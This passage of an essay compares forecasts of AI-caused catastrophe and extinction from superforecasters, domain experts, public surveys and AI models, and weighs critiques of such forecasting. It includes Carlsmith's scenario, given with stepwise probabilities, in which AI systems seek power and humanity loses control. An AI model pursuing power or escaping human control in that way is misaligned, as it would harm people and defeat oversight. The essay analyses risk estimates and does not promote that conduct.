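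Participants also disagreed about who understood the subject. Some superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look at it closely enough. One found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, until McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect. Another participant complained instead that most of the people concerned about AI risk had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their arguments. A biology expert admitted to copying everyone else on the AI questions, although this would not have affected the AI experts' median.

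Karger thought some discussions were excellent but compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Since the quality varied this much between teams, both complaints could be accurate.

### Disagreement within the groups

Estimates varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. A reader who gives the experts more weight therefore still has to choose among very different expert estimates.

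Other skilled forecasters have given much higher numbers. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record, asked 11 of its members for the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The combined answer was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. To check for bias, the group also calculated a figure for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining, which was 14%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's because a takeover need not kill everyone, but that difference could explain the gap between 14% and the superforecasters' 0.38% only if very few takeovers led to extinction.

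Superforecasters also gave somewhat different answers when they responded to a specific argument. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. In 2023, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, had some of them review the report.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
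| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build advanced AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
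| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, which mostly concern the technology and the incentives to use it. They were much less worried about the last three, where a failure has to grow into a disaster that people can't stop. So ignorance of AI can't fully explain their low estimate. How governments and companies respond to a crisis is also closer to the questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation, although they have no record with a crisis of this kind.

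The same exercise produced a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, compared with the 13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave in their follow-up survey. How AGI was defined may explain some of the gap, but two samples of superforecasters can evidently give quite different answers. Carlsmith changed his own estimate only slightly. He did not find most of the written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to the forecasts when the arguments had not convinced him.

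### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to those of people who had spent months on the questions. When FRI asked again in odds instead of percentages and showed respondents the known probabilities of some rare events, the medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

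The new format and the examples changed at the same time, so it isn't clear which mattered more. In a later test, FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less affected, because most experts already had well-thought-out views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. One reader agreed but replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the estimates enormously. FRI had not yet tried the experiment on either group when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Karger in 2024.

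The tournament's materials may also have influenced the forecasts. They included seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and another reader noticed that four were exactly 5%. The experts' first median estimate was 6%. But the superforecasters had the same list and started at 0.5%, so the list can't have influenced everyone equally.

Examples of known probabilities can also improve a forecast. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. However, no one has data on AI extinction comparable to the records of deaths from stings.

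### Doubts about any extinction probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this lack of data is a reason to keep the numbers out of policy altogether. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record. Past cases such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution are little help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no similar model exists for AI. That leaves judgement, and they argue that an ordinary forecasting record can't show who is good at judging very small risks.

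They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and only slightly. For a minimum forecast of *ε*, the better forecaster's average advantage is roughly proportional to *ε*² under a logarithmic score and *ε*³ under the Brier score. Chance variation in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed to detect the advantage grows as 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. With *ε* at 0.01, that is about a hundred million and a trillion questions, respectively.

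These numbers are so large because nearly all the questions are about events that aren't rare. A test of only rare events would be far quicker. If 500 independent events each have a 0.38% chance, about two should happen, and someone who gave each of them 3% would have expected 15. Atanasov has been leading an FRI experiment on improving forecasts of low-probability events. Such work could show who exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether skill at estimating the risks of lightning and bee stings carries over to AI. The question of carryover is the harder part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to answer.

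Narayanan and Kapoor also think the existing estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That political view doesn't make the estimates more likely to be too high than too low.

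One commenter objected that critics of forecasting unprecedented events make such a forecast themselves when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Defenders of forecasting argue more broadly that people who refuse to give a number still call the risk "negligible" or "serious", words that readers interpret very differently. Karger says that policymakers already rely on unstated estimates, and that stating them lets other people disagree.

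In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) focuses on what the forecasts are for. People often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, and even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want it in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a probability of extinction which failure to prevent. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as ones that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, because people can observe these and perhaps learn something about the larger risks.

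### Combining the numbers

A reader who needs one number could combine the two medians, 3% and 0.38%, but the result depends on the method. Their ordinary average is 1.69%. Samotsvety's method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.03/0.97 ≈ 0.0309 and 0.0038/0.9962 ≈ 0.0038, and the square root of their product is about 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.1%.

| Weight on superforecasters | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
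| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.64% | 0.47% |

The experts' higher estimate largely determines the ordinary average of the two groups. If the superforecasters had said zero, that average would still be 1.5%, while the geometric mean would be zero. But the choice of forecasters matters more here than the formula. Including only the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score lowers the ordinary average to 0.16%, about a tenth of its previous value.

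Karger resists settling on a number between the two forecasts, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He suggests checking whether a decision would change depending on which group's forecast is used. For example, in a world of eight billion people, a policy that removed a tenth of the risk of AI extinction would save about 3 million lives in expectation on the superforecasters' median forecast and 24 million on the experts'. If the policy also delayed medical advances that would have saved 1 million people, it would be worthwhile on either forecast, but if those advances would have saved 10 million, it would be worthwhile only on the experts'.

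## What resolved forecasts and the 2026 surveys add

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute scored everyone's forecasts on them, which allowed the first comparison of the superforecasters' and domain experts' accuracy in this tournament.

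FRI found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, which was not a statistically significant difference. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

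Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. That is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one member's forecast. But the simple rules don't help with forecasting extinction, which has no trend to extend.

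### The AI questions

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

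| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, the probability one group gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. If the four results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

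2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Someone who had trusted the groups equally beforehand would now favour the experts by 65 to 1.

That number is much too high, mainly because the results were not independent. Faster progress in language models than people expected would raise all four scores together. At the other extreme, suppose the Olympiad gold could happen only if the other three results did too. Then the probability of all four is the probability of the gold, 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters, and the factor is 3.7. The right factor is probably between 3.7 and 65, and I doubt anyone can say where without knowing how the forecasters thought the results were connected.

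FRI also highlighted these four results as surprises, and a group that expects rapid change will look good on a list of surprises.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. It also makes it slightly less likely that the experts' lead on AI reflected special insight.

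Even a fair factor for the AI questions would measure only skill at forecasting what AI can do, and extinction depends on much else. In their review of Carlsmith's report, superforecasters mainly doubted that a failure would grow into a disaster nobody could stop, and a benchmark score is little evidence of whether it would. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives an example of how skill at forecasting technology can fail to carry over to other subjects. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, was largely right about the technology, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed.

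The choice of factor also matters less than it seems. Giving the two groups equal weight produces an average extinction forecast of 1.7%. Weighting the experts 3.7 to 1 raises it to about 2.4%, and weighting them 65 to 1 raises it to just under the experts' median of 3%.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

To test directly whether accuracy was linked to beliefs about risk, FRI sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results don't support the idea, suggested by the reciprocal scores, that better forecasters see less danger, or the idea that they see more.

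This is compatible with the experts' lead on AI. The accuracy scores cover every topic, so someone could score well by being right about hydrogen and missile tests while misjudging language models. Many questions also asked about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. A more relevant test would compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with estimates of AI risk, though with so few questions the result would be noisy.

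The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030, the same year as most of the cruxes from the 2023 study. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Other questions cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These bear more directly on the groups' disagreement about whether AI will transform the economy.

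If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, the catastrophe forecasts themselves will be almost useless for testing which group was right, because both thought one was very unlikely. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by then, and experts gave it 0.35%. Without such a disaster, the likelihood ratio is 0.9999/0.9965, or about 1.003 in the superforecasters' favour.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

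Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress outside this tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a forecasting exercise on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters and machine learning researchers both gave forecasts that were too low at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

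Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and later joined FRI's expert panel. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most panellists'. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

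Todd blames part of this error on forecasters treating benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step to take a score from 10% to only 12% will guess far too low.

The experts' lead did not always make their forecasts accurate. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

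Some forecasters predicted AI progress well, and others overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%.

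Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Many superforecasters in the tournament also seemed to expect a fairly ordinary economy, even with very capable AI. They have been wrong about how fast AI would advance. Their view of the economy has held up so far, although a few years is a short test of a forecast about the century.

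### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, while the tournament took its participants dozens of hours.

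The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in a survey from April and May 2026, the superforecasters on the panel no longer expected slower AI development than the experts did. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

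The same survey asked 264 experts and superforecasters a question they had also answered nine months earlier, about how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more.

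If the two groups now agree on timelines, timelines can't explain any remaining disagreement about catastrophe. The next survey, from May and June 2026, used nearly the same definition of an AI catastrophe as the tournament: the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The medians without a scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

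| Experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes rapid progress as increasing risk roughly fivefold. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Forecasters on both sides explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

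The experts' 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that Hadshar reports for the tournament's AI experts. The two figures come from different people, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried. More than half of the experts in LEAP's second survey were economists or think-tank staff. The lower figure is consistent with the suspicion that the tournament's recruitment raised the 2022 median, but four years of news between the surveys could also have affected the estimates. LEAP did not repeat the tournament's extinction question, so its results can't be used to update the 3% and 0.38%.

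In FRI's summary, superforecasters gave a median 70% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event happened, it had an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A disaster of this size falls far short of the 10% threshold, for which the summary's text gives no superforecaster medians.

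So superforecasters can't simply be dismissing harm from AI. Their answers are consistent with the doubts about escalation in the Carlsmith review. Some panellists argued explicitly that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Whether that happens depends on politics as much as technology.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. AIRO reports the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each week, according to FRI, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

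The first medians for an AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The medians are well above those of LEAP's experts and close to those of the tournament's AI experts, who gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. But the tournament's results are public and widely discussed, so they could have been in the models' training data or search results, and the similarity may not be independent confirmation.

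The case for taking the models seriously rests on their accuracy on shorter-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions for it in 2024 and has used a statistical extrapolation since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment employs the superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but FRI acknowledges the same weakness.

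A contest with current human forecasters gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the margin was about 20 points. Superforecasters had been ahead of the experts in predicting this progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes an earlier LEAP survey in which superforecasters expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human baseline by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

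Skill on these questions may not carry over to AIRO's. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, in FRI's tests about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. FRI is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

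Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AIRO's risk forecasts depend partly on its models' forecasts of AI capabilities. When each model's estimate was conditioned on capabilities six months later being at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. If that relationship is accurate and the models continue to underestimate progress, their forecasts of catastrophe are probably too low.
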